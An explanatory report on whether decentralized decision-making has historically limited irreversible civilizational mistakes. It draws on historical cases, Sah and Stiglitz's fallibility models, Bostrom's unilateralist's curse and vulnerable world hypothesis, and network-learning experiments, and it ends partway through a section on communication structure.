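# Decentralized action as a historical brake on irreversible civilizational mistakes

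## The claim and how it can be tested

Humanity has made many large mistakes, but so far none has ended civilization or closed off its future. One explanation, the decentralization hypothesis, is that these mistakes stayed limited because many separate actors decided for themselves and seldom took the same risk at the same time. Philosophers and economic historians have argued over versions of this idea since the eighteenth century, mostly while asking why Europe stayed divided and what it gained from that. People who study long-term risks have since taken it up because new technology might put one group in charge of everything or cause everyone to make the same mistake.

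Two twentieth-century mistakes, one confined to a single country and the other nearly worldwide, illustrate the question. In 1958 the Chinese government began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign that forced peasants into communes and moved farm labour into steelmaking. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people, all of them in China. Other governments had not joined the campaign, and their harvests did not fail. Leaded petrol, by contrast, spread across the world after American companies began to sell it in 1923, because a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. By the 1970s nearly all the world's petrol contained lead, which damages children's brains, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. Hundreds of governments and firms had each made the same choice without any ruler imposing it on the world.

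So the crudest form of the hypothesis, that more decision-makers always means less damage, already looks doubtful. A better form needs more precisely defined terms.

### A claim about power and a claim about timing

The claim about power is that nobody has ever been able to commit all of humanity to a course of action. The claim about timing is that synchronized experiments were rare. A synchronized experiment is an untested change made in most of the world at nearly the same time, leaving no unchanged group for comparison. One claim can be true while the other is false. Leaded petrol came close to being a synchronized experiment even though nobody ruled the world, and a world ruler could in principle avoid such experiments by trying each new policy in one province first.

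In this report, a decider is any person, state, firm or body that can commit a population to a course of action. It must also be able to refuse, so a separate name or flag is not enough. One commenter under the LessWrong post *The Technology of Liberalism* argues that the spread of military power, especially offensive power, is what matters, because people can be very productive and still be slaves. The commenter may well be right about who gets to refuse, but a world in which many actors can threaten their neighbours also has more unilateral risk, meaning danger that any one decider can impose on everyone by acting alone.

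The opposite of many deciders is a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify. Bostrom also allows for a singleton with no ruler, which could form if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values. Their many governments would then count as something close to one decider for the purposes of the hypothesis.

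The independence of deciders is therefore at least as important as their number. Deciders are independent to the extent that one's error does not change the chance that the others will make it too. Suppose two countries each have a one-in-ten chance of adopting a ruinous policy. If they judge independently, both adopt it one time in a hundred. If one always copies the other, both adopt it one time in ten. The average number of ruined countries is the same either way, so independence does not improve anyone's judgment, but it does make it less likely that everyone is wrong together. Errors are correlated when many deciders make the same one because they share information, tools, incentives or a model to copy.

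How bad it is for everyone to make the same mistake depends on whether the damage can be repaired. An irreversible mistake is one that later choices cannot repair, or can repair only over a span far longer than a human life. A bounded mistake leaves enough people, places or knowledge unharmed for recovery. Both terms here refer to civilization as a whole, because every famine is irreversible for the people it kills. The Great Leap Forward was terrible, but on that scale it was a bounded mistake.

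Lock-in is a state of affairs that later generations can no longer change. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, argues that values, institutions and distributions of power could become permanent during the coming century even without a deadly catastrophe. This literature sets a high bar for permanence. The philosopher William MacAskill's definition, quoted in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, refers to effects about as persistent as extinction.

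Letting decisions expire can also keep mistakes repairable, regardless of how many deciders there are. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless renewed, for instance after twenty years. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and the satellite organization Intelsat, whose founders began with interim agreements and opened talks on permanent ones five years later. The temporary start helped bring countries other than the United States on board. A single world government could follow the same rule, if it could be trusted to let its own powers lapse. This matters for the test, since some past mistakes may have stayed repairable because they were temporary rather than because someone else had abstained.

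### How many deciders could limit damage

The simplest mechanism is containment, meaning that those who did not make the error do not suffer from it. Chinese grain policy emptied granaries in China but not in India or Japan. Containment depends more on the physical nature of the harm than on politics. A border contains the harm from a bad farm policy but does much less to contain a virus or a gas that mixes into the atmosphere.

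Decision-makers who did not adopt a policy show others what the alternative would have brought. Without that comparison, a population in trouble can always blame another cause, such as the weather. By the late 1970s Chinese leaders could compare China with Japan and Singapore, and Deng Xiaoping visited both in 1978, the year China's market reforms began. But comparison helps only if someone looks at the evidence and is free to act on it. Soviet collectivization had led to a famine that killed millions in 1932 and 1933. This evidence did not stop the Chinese government from collectivizing its own farms two decades later, partly because the Soviet government had hidden it and partly because China was using the Soviet Union as its model.

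Recovery here means what other societies can supply after a mistake: people, seed, food, knowledge and institutions. In 1961 China began buying large amounts of wheat from Canada and Australia, which had wheat to sell because their farms had kept operating as before.

Bostrom describes similar processes for a state that stagnates or sets up a ruinous economic system. Competitors may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign technology may seep in, and more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. These are plausible correctives, but invasion is violent, and several of them take decades, during which people inside the failing state continue to suffer from the error. None of them would operate in a singleton that had gone bad, because, as Bostrom puts it, "all the eggs are in one basket". He adds that a good singleton might reduce this risk by deliberately keeping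 a variety of societies within itself.

Of the three mechanisms, containment works best when deciders have little contact with each other, while comparison and recovery need travel, trade and news, which also let deciders copy one another's errors. If the hypothesis is right, the best-protected world has a moderate amount of contact, enough for deciders to learn from their neighbours but not so much that everyone adopts a new idea at once. We cannot assume that history supplied that amount.

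### Where the idea comes from

The eighteenth-century version of the claim was about liberty rather than mistakes. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that Asia had always had great empires, while in Europe "these could never subsist". He argued that Asia's wide plains favoured large states, which only despotism could hold together, while Europe's natural divisions produced many nations of moderate size in which law could rule. The evidence for this argument is poor, and Céline Spector, in a scholarly dictionary on Montesquieu, asks whether its picture of Asia is a myth that flatters Europe.

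Six years earlier, David Hume had come much closer to the modern idea. In a 1742 essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Hume on the Rise And Progress of the Arts And Sciences* (2022), he argued that small states favour learning by "stopping the progress of authority as well as that of power". He thought reputation could crush free thought as thoroughly as a king could, but that jealousy kept neighbouring states that trade and exchange ideas from accepting one another's judgements too easily. His contrasting case was China, where he said one language and one law let the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread "easily from one corner of the empire to the other", and later generations did not dare to dispute what their ancestors had all accepted (quoted in Thousand Nations' *David Hume on Chinese Tech Stagnation*, 2011).

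Hume is describing correlated error. His states are in constant contact, but rivalry protects them by making them reluctant to copy each other. His theory of how errors spread is good, but the passage is less trustworthy as history because he had little information about China. Dodds (2018), in *'One vast empire'*, notes that references to China in the Scottish Enlightenment were few and fragmentary, and that Hume also considered whether Chinese government might be an example for Western nations.

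In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper defended piecemeal reform, which changes one institution at a time, against attempts to redesign a whole society from a blueprint. When a small reform fails, the damage is modest and the reformers can see what caused it. When everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the harm, and the planners have strong reasons to silence people who complain. Popper was writing about the size of a change rather than decentralization, and a single government can reform piecemeal. But his argument also gives a reason to fear societies all making the same change at once, because this removes the comparison that would have shown people that something had gone wrong.

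Jared Diamond recast the argument as one about single decisions. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), he wrote that in China "a decision by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation", while Europe had dozens or hundreds of competing small states (quoted in Ko, Koyama and Sng, *Unified China and Divided Europe*, 2018). The usual example is the end of the Ming dynasty's ocean voyages. Economists such as Raaj Sah have also expressed the general worry about fallible rulers mathematically.

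Bostrom's essay extends the argument to the whole planet. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. The essay warns about a singleton but also lists things that only a singleton might achieve: preventing arms races, stopping a wasteful scramble for space, keeping one group from seizing a decisive technological lead, and steering away from evolutionary paths that end badly. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, develops the last of these into what I think is the most serious objection to the hypothesis.

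Competition between actors can push the world in a direction that almost none of them would have chosen. Assadi's main example is the rise of agriculture, which competitive pressure brought about without anyone deciding on it. If that is right, humanity can become committed to a course that nobody had the power to commit it to, partly because there are many decision-makers. Assadi writes that a world government, strong coordination among states, or a strong advantage for defence could in principle stop such pressures.

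Advocates of decentralization tend to overlook this problem. Cosmos Institute's *The Philosophical Roots of Decentralized AI* draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek to argue that central projects run fewer parallel experiments and that "when they fail, they fail completely". The reasoning about parallel experiments is sound but limited. The essay also says that decentralized systems consistently do better, which is the claim that needs evidence, and it relies on people copying whatever succeeds, a process that spreads harmful products such as leaded petrol as well as good ideas.

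In online discussion of MacAskill's work, even some people who accept the historical claim doubt that it will hold in the future. One commenter grants that decentralization and competition have apparently been better for moral progress, but expects that AI-optimized persuasion could replace human debate whether or not power is concentrated, and suggests that a sufficiently wise ruler could set up new ways to make moral progress. The forum post *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* predicts that a central economy run by superintelligent AI would avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. Such a system might err less often, but the hypothesis is about what happens when it does err.

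A more surprising argument from the same debates is that correlation can be desirable. Suppose the future is good only if two things go right, each with a probability of one half, and worth nothing if either fails. Both go right a quarter of the time if they are independent, but half the time if a single decision-maker gets either both right or both wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but it is an argument for accepting a large gamble, and it leaves open whether separate decision-makers limited past mistakes.

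### What would count for and against it

Each mechanism makes a prediction that a historical case can bear out or contradict.

| Mechanism | Evidence for the hypothesis | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Containment | Damage tracks the share of deciders who erred | Harm reaches everyone, whoever abstained |
| Comparison | People see how the abstainers fared and change course | No unchanged group remains, or people ignore it |
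| Recovery | Abstainers supply food, seed, people or knowledge | Only joint action by nearly all deciders ends the harm |

The containment test is the easiest to apply. If a tenth of the world's deciders adopt a harmful practice and the world suffers about a tenth of the damage that universal adoption would have done, abstaining limited the damage. If one adopter is enough to do nearly all the damage, abstaining was useless, and having more deciders only increased the number who might adopt the practice. The great auk, a flightless seabird of the North Atlantic, died out in the 1840s after centuries of hunting. A crew that left the birds alone did not save them, because another crew could take them instead. The extinction was an irreversible mistake, though small on the scale of civilization, and many separate deciders contributed to it.

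People's reasons for abstaining also matter. Some refuse a new practice because they have judged it bad, which is what Hume had in mind. Others cannot afford it or have not yet heard of it. Poverty and slow news protect people just as well while they last, but they disappear as the world grows richer and better connected, so a record of safety that depended on them is weak evidence about future safety.

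The hardest rival explanation to rule out is that past decision-makers lacked the power to do more damage. No government in 1958 could have starved the whole world through farm policy, no matter how many others copied it. A case supports the hypothesis only if the error could have gone much further and separate refusals stopped it. Leaded petrol doesn't qualify, because almost nobody refused it for decades. Civilization survived it because lead at those doses injured people without killing most of them.

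## Models of independent, copied and unilateral mistakes

Dividing control among separate deciders can limit the damage from a mistake. Suppose each decider has a 10% chance of making a ruinous choice, which destroys everything under that decider's control. If one decider governs all of humanity, there is a 10% chance of losing everyone. Now suppose that ten deciders each govern a tenth of humanity and choose independently. The expected loss is still 10% of humanity, but the chance of losing everyone falls to 0.1 to the tenth power, or 1 in 10 billion, because all ten would have to choose badly. The chance of losing half of humanity or more is about 0.16%.

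Disasters, however, become much more common. At least one of the ten will choose badly about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), whereas the single decider errs only 10% of the time. A divided world therefore has many more ruined countries but is far more likely to survive. These figures assume that the deciders err independently and that each can harm only its own share of humanity. Most of the theory concerns what happens when one of these assumptions fails.

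### Fallible rulers

*Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991) applies this reasoning to political authority. In Sah's model, a society has few or many "preceptors", meaning leaders, planners and senior officials with significant power. All of them are fallible, some more than others, and nobody can fully tell which before appointing them. Sah compares them to investment managers who each independently manage an equal share of a society's wealth. If the managers come at random from one pool, and each does equally well with a large or small fund, replacing one manager with several leaves the average return unchanged but makes returns steadier. In the ten-decider example, the standard deviation of the loss (a measure of how far results typically stray from the average) falls from 30% of humanity to about 9.5%.

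Volatility can bring good surprises, so steadiness is not obviously better. Sah notes that a centralized society may get a Lee Kuan Yew as well as an Idi Amin. Volatility is harmful in the model because there is a threshold. If a society's stock of physical and human capital falls below it, later performance drops sharply, and one bad dictator can do enough damage in a few periods to hold the society back for many more. In Sah's fairly mild example, a country loses its credit rating, borrowing becomes exorbitant, and projects already under way stop. For civilization as a whole, the threshold is the point beyond which the survivors could not rebuild.

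Whether dividing authority helps at all depends on where that threshold lies.

| Loss that would be ruinous | Chance with one decider | Chance with ten independent deciders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of humanity or more | 10% | 65% |
| 20% or more | 10% | 26% |
| 30% or more | 10% | 7% |
| 40% or more | 10% | 1.3% |
| 50% or more | 10% | 0.16% |
| Everyone | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

If civilization could not survive the loss of a fifth of its people, ten deciders would be more dangerous than one. Past societies could often survive greater losses. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. But a society that depends on long supply chains might not survive a loss as large as medieval Europe's, which would weaken the case for many deciders.

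Sah discusses two reasons why a centralized society might do better on average. The first is coordination. Lenin hoped that all of society would become "a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners expected collective farms to gain from having one authority allocate machinery and other resources. Sah replies that coordination needs communication, which garbles information and causes delay, so beyond some point more coordination does harm. The second reason is that when more depends on a few people, a society will try harder to choose them on merit, as imperial China did with its examinations and Britain did with its colonial civil services. Sah replies that candidates learn to pass the tests through coaching, and that the qualities a society needs change faster than its tests do. A larger group of rulers is more likely to include someone with the qualities that turn out to matter.

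These replies limit the advantages of centralization but do not show that those advantages are small, and Sah does not claim that the two kinds of society have the same average. In the example, any improvement in the single decider's judgment would bring its expected loss below that of the ten. But to match the ten on the chance of losing half of humanity or more, the single decider would have to cut its error rate about sixtyfold, from 10% to 0.16%.

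Sah's historical evidence is suggestive at best. Most developing countries after the Second World War had highly centralized governments, and most performed poorly, with exceptions such as South Korea and Singapore. Sah reads these results as support for the model, but they could equally mean that centralization lowers average performance rather than making it more volatile. Economists have since tested the prediction about volatility statistically.

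A related model shows how deciders can lose their independence while their number stays the same. Sah and Stiglitz, in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), compare two organizations with two managers each. In one, each manager picks their own successor, while in the other, the senior manager picks both. Competent managers choose better successors, so when one person makes both choices, the organization more often ends up with two competent managers or two incompetent ones. Similarly, ten provincial governors who all owe their posts to one emperor are likely to share the emperor's blind spots.

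### Copied and synchronized errors

Suppose all ten deciders copy a single choice in one round out of five. The chance of total loss in a round rises to 0.2 × 0.1, or about 2%, which is 200 million times higher than with full independence. Over twenty rounds, the chance is 33%, compared with 88% if one decider chose for everyone. Having ten deciders still helps, but occasional copying removes most of the protection that full independence would provide.

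Adding deciders does almost nothing to restore it. A thousand deciders who all copy one choice in a fifth of rounds still face a 2% chance of total loss in each round. More generally, the variance of the total is σ²[1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ], where σ² is the variance of one decider's result, N is the number of deciders and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. As N grows, this falls towards ρσ². Halving copying would halve the chance of total loss, while doubling the number of deciders from ten to twenty would leave it practically unchanged. Copying also spreads good ideas and saves everyone the effort of working things out alone. Researchers have run experiments on networks to see how much contact makes groups settle on a wrong answer.

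The twenty-round figures also assume that every ruined region recovers before the next round. With recovery, the chance that ten independent deciders ever all fail in the same round is about 2 in a billion. Without it, each region has an 88% chance of ruin at some point in the twenty rounds, and there is a 27% chance that all ten end up ruined. Independence mostly ensures that some region is left to help the others rebuild, and over a long period that help provides most of the safety.

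Ecologists reached the same conclusion about animals. In 1969 Richard Levins modelled a species as a set of local populations that occasionally die out, with migrants from surviving populations resettling the empty patches. The share of occupied patches, p, changes at the rate cp(1 − p) − ep, where c is the colonization rate and e is the local extinction rate. The species persists if c is greater than e, and p then settles at 1 − e/c. If c is 0.4 and e is 0.1, p settles at 0.75, even though every local population eventually dies out.

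Levins's equation assumes that local extinctions happen at different times. If a drought strikes every patch in the same year, the local populations can all disappear, leaving no migrants to resettle the patches. Patrick Moran, who studied Canadian lynx, showed in 1953 that shared weather can make populations rise and fall together even if they have no contact with each other. Human decision-makers can likewise make the same error without copying each other, because they face the same prices, shortages or fears.

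Migration can also synchronize populations. Sutirth Dey and Amitabh Joshi tested this in 2006 with laboratory populations of fruit flies. Low migration kept the local populations out of step, which stabilized the total, but high migration synchronized them and removed this benefit. This fits the suggestion that a moderate amount of contact protects best, though the analogy is limited because people, unlike flies, can see an error elsewhere and decide not to copy it.

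### The value of waiting

Some practices are good or bad for everyone alike, so the timing of their adoption matters more than whether people judge them independently. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the economics of such timing in 1974, using the development of wilderness as their case. Someone who preserves a valley can still develop it next year, but flooding it is irreversible. If better information will arrive later, preservation has extra value because it keeps the choice open. Arrow and Fisher showed that this holds even for a decision-maker who cares only about the average result and not about risk.

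Suppose a new practice has a 90% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being bad. Each region that adopts it gains 1 if it is good and permanently loses 5 if it is bad. If ten regions adopt it at once, the expected total gain is 9 − 5, or 4. If one region tries it first and the other nine follow only if it goes well, the expected gain is 0.4 for the first region and 8.1 for the other nine combined, or 8.5 in total, minus whatever is lost through the delay. The worst possible loss also falls from 50 to 5.

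This is the strongest theoretical reason to fear synchronized experiments, and it depends little on the number of deciders, since a world government could run trials too. Separate deciders may learn from one another's trials without planning to, because some are slower or more cautious. But each would prefer that somebody else go first, and a country that fears falling behind its rivals may not wait for the result. The others also learn nothing from a trial if the harm takes longer to appear than they are willing to wait. For example, cars ran well on leaded petrol from the beginning, but the harm was much harder to see.

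### Projects that anyone can start or anyone can stop

In the examples so far, each decider controls only its own region. Sah and Stiglitz mainly study people who decide on projects for an organization they share. In what they call a polyarchy, either of two members can accept a project, and each reviews what the other has rejected. In a hierarchy, both must accept it. If each member accepts a project with probability p, the polyarchy accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the hierarchy with probability p².

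Suppose each member accepts a good project 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. The polyarchy then accepts 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones. Let a be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good one, x₂ the loss from a bad one, and p₁ and p₂ the chances that a member accepts a good and a bad project. The polyarchy does better when ax₁p₁(1 − p₁) is greater than (1 − a)x₂p₂(1 − p₂). Members split on a project with probability 2p(1 − p), so the condition holds when the projects they split on are worth accepting on average. When a bad project could end civilization, x₂ is enormous and the hierarchy does far better.

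Sah's examples from business and science point the other way. When photocopying became feasible, nearly all the major office equipment companies saw no attractive market in it, but Xerox went ahead. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options before one of them accepted it. A single company or journal deciding for everyone might have stopped either idea. But a failed photocopier would have hurt few people beyond Xerox and its investors, so we can learn little from these cases about projects whose failure would hurt everyone.

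A hierarchy of ten accepts a bad project 1 time in 10 billion but also turns down 65% of good ones. A polyarchy of ten accepts almost every good project but also 65% of bad ones. The members of both groups judge equally well and equally independently. So to judge whether a world is safe, we need to know whether one decider can commit the rest, as well as how many deciders there are.

Mixed arrangements can do better than either extreme. Suppose there are two teams of two, and either team can approve a project if both its members agree. Together they accept about 96% of good projects and 2% of bad ones, which beats a single decider on both counts. Sah and Stiglitz compare this, "rather loosely", to a market economy made up of firms. They prove that enough layers of such teams would screen projects perfectly, and that only the cost of the reviews prevents this. The proof assumes that reviewers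 make errors independently. Sah later pointed out that people who work together can contaminate one another's information, which makes extra reviewers less useful than they would be if their errors were independent.

### The unilateralist's curse

Now suppose that an error by any one of the ten deciders harms everyone, with the rest of the example unchanged. A single decider for all of humanity still gives a 10% chance of total loss, but ten deciders now give a 65% chance, because one bad choice is enough.

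Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this can happen even when everyone means well. In their model, any one of several agents can take a step that affects them all, and each wants to take it only if it serves the common good. Each agent estimates the step's value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful, the agent who overestimates its value most may still take it, whatever the others think. When each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the step's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that at least one of four agents acts is about 50%.

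The average of many independent estimates tends to get closer to the truth as a group grows, which is why crowds can be wise. But the highest estimate gets further above the truth, and when anyone can act alone, the person with the highest estimate decides. In 1859 many people in Australia could have imported wild rabbits. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two for hunting, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm", and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues also cite the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, who worked out how the hydrogen bomb functions and published it because they believed nuclear secrecy was worse. At most four governments had known the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Releasing the rabbits was clearly a mistake, but Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing the bomb article was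 one.

The simplest of the three proposed remedies is for the agents to share their information and reasoning before any of them acts. This fails when the agents cannot identify each other, or when sharing the information would itself be dangerous.

An agent can also correct for the curse on its own by imagining that its estimate is the highest and that everyone else thinks the step is a mistake, then asking whether the step still looks worthwhile. Sensible bidders at auctions do something similar, since the winner is often the person who most overvalued the item. In one version of the model, an agent that would act on any positive estimate if it were the only agent should act only on estimates above 0.54 standard deviations of the error when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four. Sah and Stiglitz had already found the same effect in polyarchies, whose members do best with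 stricter standards because nobody will check what they approve.

The third remedy is for agents to think for themselves but defer to the group when they act. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards acting, although a majority vote is better. If the ten deciders vote and a bad step needs six votes, the chance of taking it falls from 65% to about 0.015%, far below the 10% risk from a single ruler. American biologists set a precedent in 1974 when they agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until a conference at Asilomar the following year produced guidelines.

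Voting is the most promising of these remedies because it combines separate judgment with joint action, but it has two weaknesses. First, if all ten voters copy one opinion a fifth of the time, the chance of a bad decision goes back up to about 2%. Second, someone has to make the losers comply. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that can each alter the world's climate, one of which votes but intends to go ahead whatever the result. The vote gives no protection unless the other four can stop it.

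One objection to the principle of conformity is that much of human progress came from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably opposed a leak. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They add that scholars in past centuries may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse pushed them closer to the right amount of defiance, and that this excessive deference may since have weakened in science. Both answers are plausible guesses, but neither shows that conformity would have served people better. The principle makes most sense for steps that nobody can reverse, where one bad maverick can do the most harm.

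The curse also works in reverse when everyone must agree. If each of ten members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly vetoing a good measure, somebody vetoes it 65% of the time. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto its resolutions. Having many separate deciders can therefore leave humanity exposed to a danger that only joint action would remove.

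### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The agents in these models want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a world that also contains people who want to cause destruction. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups within their borders, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Civilization might recover from that, so the hypothesis covers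 bounded mistakes as well as irreversible ones.

In Bostrom's best-known example, "easy nukes", anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be about eight thousand people, and deterrence would not work on all of them. This is the unilateralist's curse with billions of deciders, except that those who act intend harm. In "safe first strike", by contrast, only a few states have the weapons, but each has a strong incentive to attack before the others do. More peaceful leaders could make a large difference in that case, but even a great improvement in average human character would barely reduce the danger from easy nukes.

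Bostrom also describes technologies with a hidden flaw, which people would choose to use even if they coordinated perfectly. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American scientists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before the Castle Bravo test in 1954, they predicted a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Fallout from the larger explosion poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the scientists had made an equally serious mistake about the atmosphere, other governments' restraint would not have saved anyone.

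As a general protection, Bostrom proposes much stronger policing within states and much stronger global governance. In one version, everyone wears a device that constantly transmits video and sound. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Bostrom repeats his earlier warning about relying on a single government. In the example, this remedy replaces the 65% danger from ten unilateral deciders with the 10% danger from one. The danger could fall below 10% only if the government drew on many independent judgments and people could still correct it.

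The hypothesis is unproven. Bostrom considers it an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson replies in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that nobody has shown data in which small groups become more destructive over time, whether through guns, germs or hacking. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects people to eventually discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that let an ordinary person do catastrophic damage, though he grants that none is known today. He adds that the order of discoveries matters, because a recipe may be harmless if a defence already exists. Hanson is right that the claimed trend lacks evidence, but past attacks are weak evidence about a capability that nobody has yet had.

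### Small harms that add up

In a commons problem, regions can cause great collective harm without anyone being mistaken or malicious. Suppose a practice gives the region that adopts it 2 units of benefit but does 10 units of harm, spread evenly over all ten regions. Each region suffers only 1 unit of the harm it causes, so adopting the practice leaves it 1 unit better off whatever the others do. But if all ten adopt it, each gains 2 units and suffers 10. Someone deciding for all ten regions would compare a benefit of 20 with a harm of 100 and refuse.

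The same logic discourages people from paying for protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that in a very large group, others may provide a shared good even if you contribute nothing, so you can enjoy it for free. Bostrom's example of a commons disaster is a much worse version of global warming. He suspects that if some private action saved each person less than 1% of their income, perhaps half the world would take it, even if the combined effect devastated civilization.

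Commons problems are hard for the decentralization hypothesis because they make deciders' choices correlated even when nobody copies anyone else. Everyone faces the same incentive, and anyone who abstains bears the whole burden but shares the benefit with everyone else. Competition can add to that burden. In Assadi's example of agriculture, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, but farming fed more people per unit of land, so farming societies tended to win when the two fought over territory. Foragers who refused to farm lost their land, so they did not remain as a healthy comparison group for long.

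The economist Jack Hirshleifer, in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983), distinguished public goods by whether they depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, the smallest contribution (weakest link) or the largest (best shot). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the three types with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work people put into one wall, on the height of the wall's lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the tallest.

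Having many deciders is a great advantage when protection depends on the best shot, meaning that one success protects everybody. If ten countries each have an independent 10% chance of failing to develop some vital defence, all ten fail only 1 time in 10 billion. When protection depends on the weakest link, so that one failure exposes everyone, the same ten countries leave everyone exposed 65% of the time. But incentives partly offset this arithmetic. Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a shared good more under the best-shot rule than in the ordinary case where contributions add up, and much less under the weakest-link rule. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can hope that somebody else will provide the good, while under the weakest-link rule, a person who neglects their part loses their own protection too. Very high stakes can overcome the temptation to wait. The *Resources* magazine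 article "Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods" argues that a single country would have reason enough to deflect an asteroid on course for Earth.

Varian adds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they gain members who differ in how burdensome they find effort, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds it very burdensome. Adding members makes no difference if they are all identical. Variety among deciders therefore harms a system that fails whenever its worst member does, although it helps in Sah's model by making it more likely that someone has the right qualities.

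People can sometimes change which rule applies. Hirshleifer imagined a low island called Anarchia, where each owner builds a section of the sea dyke and the lowest section determines whether the island floods. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a cautious owner could also build a dyke along the inland boundary. If two people each own half of a square island, protecting the halves separately takes five side-lengths of dyke, while a shared outer ring takes four. The extra length keeps one owner's carelessness from flooding the other's half. Firebreaks and quarantines work the same way, so how far a mistake spreads depends partly on the barriers people set up beforehand.

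The table sorts errors by how far one bad choice spreads and by what connects the deciders' choices. Its percentages come from the ten-decider example.

| Type of error | Example | Effect of many deciders | Change from one decider to ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local harm, independent choices | A ruinous farm policy in one country | Help greatly | Total loss falls from 10% to 1 in 10 billion |
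| Local harm, choices sometimes copied | Collectivization on the Soviet model | Help, but adding more makes little difference | Total loss falls from 10% to about 2% if all copy one round in five |
| Local harm, choices always copied | Leaded petrol, nearly | Do nothing | Total loss stays at 10% |
| Hidden flaw in a new practice | A technology with delayed side effects | Help only if some wait and the harm shows in time | Depends on timing |
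| One act harms everyone | Releasing rabbits in Australia | Hurt | Total loss rises from 10% to 65% |
| One refusal blocks a joint measure | A mistaken Security Council veto | Hurt | Wrongly blocked measures rise from 10% to 65% |
| Small harms add up | Greenhouse gas emissions | Hurt | One decider refuses, while ten all adopt |
| Nobody supplies a defence that one success would provide | Deflecting an asteroid | Help if somebody is willing to pay | Failure falls from 10% to 1 in 10 billion |

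## Experiments on how fast communication affects group learning

Groups that share every result at once sometimes settle on a worse answer than groups whose members hear from only a few neighbours. Researchers have found this effect in simulations and in experiments with people, but they disagree about how common it is.

In a typical experiment, several people work on the same problem over multiple rounds. After each round, they see their own score and the choices and scores of their neighbours in a network set up by the experimenter. They can then copy someone or try something new. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone else's results. In a ring, each person sees only the results of the two people next to them, so a discovery takes many rounds to spread. Simulations replace the people with programs that follow fixed rules, which lets researchers repeat a run thousands of times.

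### How a group can give up on the better option

Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example with four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who are comparing a new treatment with an old one. They already know the old treatment's success rate, so they learn only from tests of the new one. Each researcher uses whichever treatment seems better. At the start, C and D think the new treatment is probably better and test it, while A and B stay with the old one.

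The new treatment is better, but both tests by chance come out slightly against it. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, anyone who sees one result multiplies their odds in favour of the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The table shows each researcher's belief that the new treatment is better. Its last column applies the same rule to a ring in which C and D are not neighbours.

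| Researcher | At the start | Afterwards, if everyone sees both results | Afterwards, in the ring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33% | 18% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% | 41% |
| D | 66% | 46% | 56% |

If everyone sees both results, all four now prefer the old treatment. Nobody tests the new one again, so no later evidence can correct the mistake. Two unlucky results in the first round happen 16% of the time.

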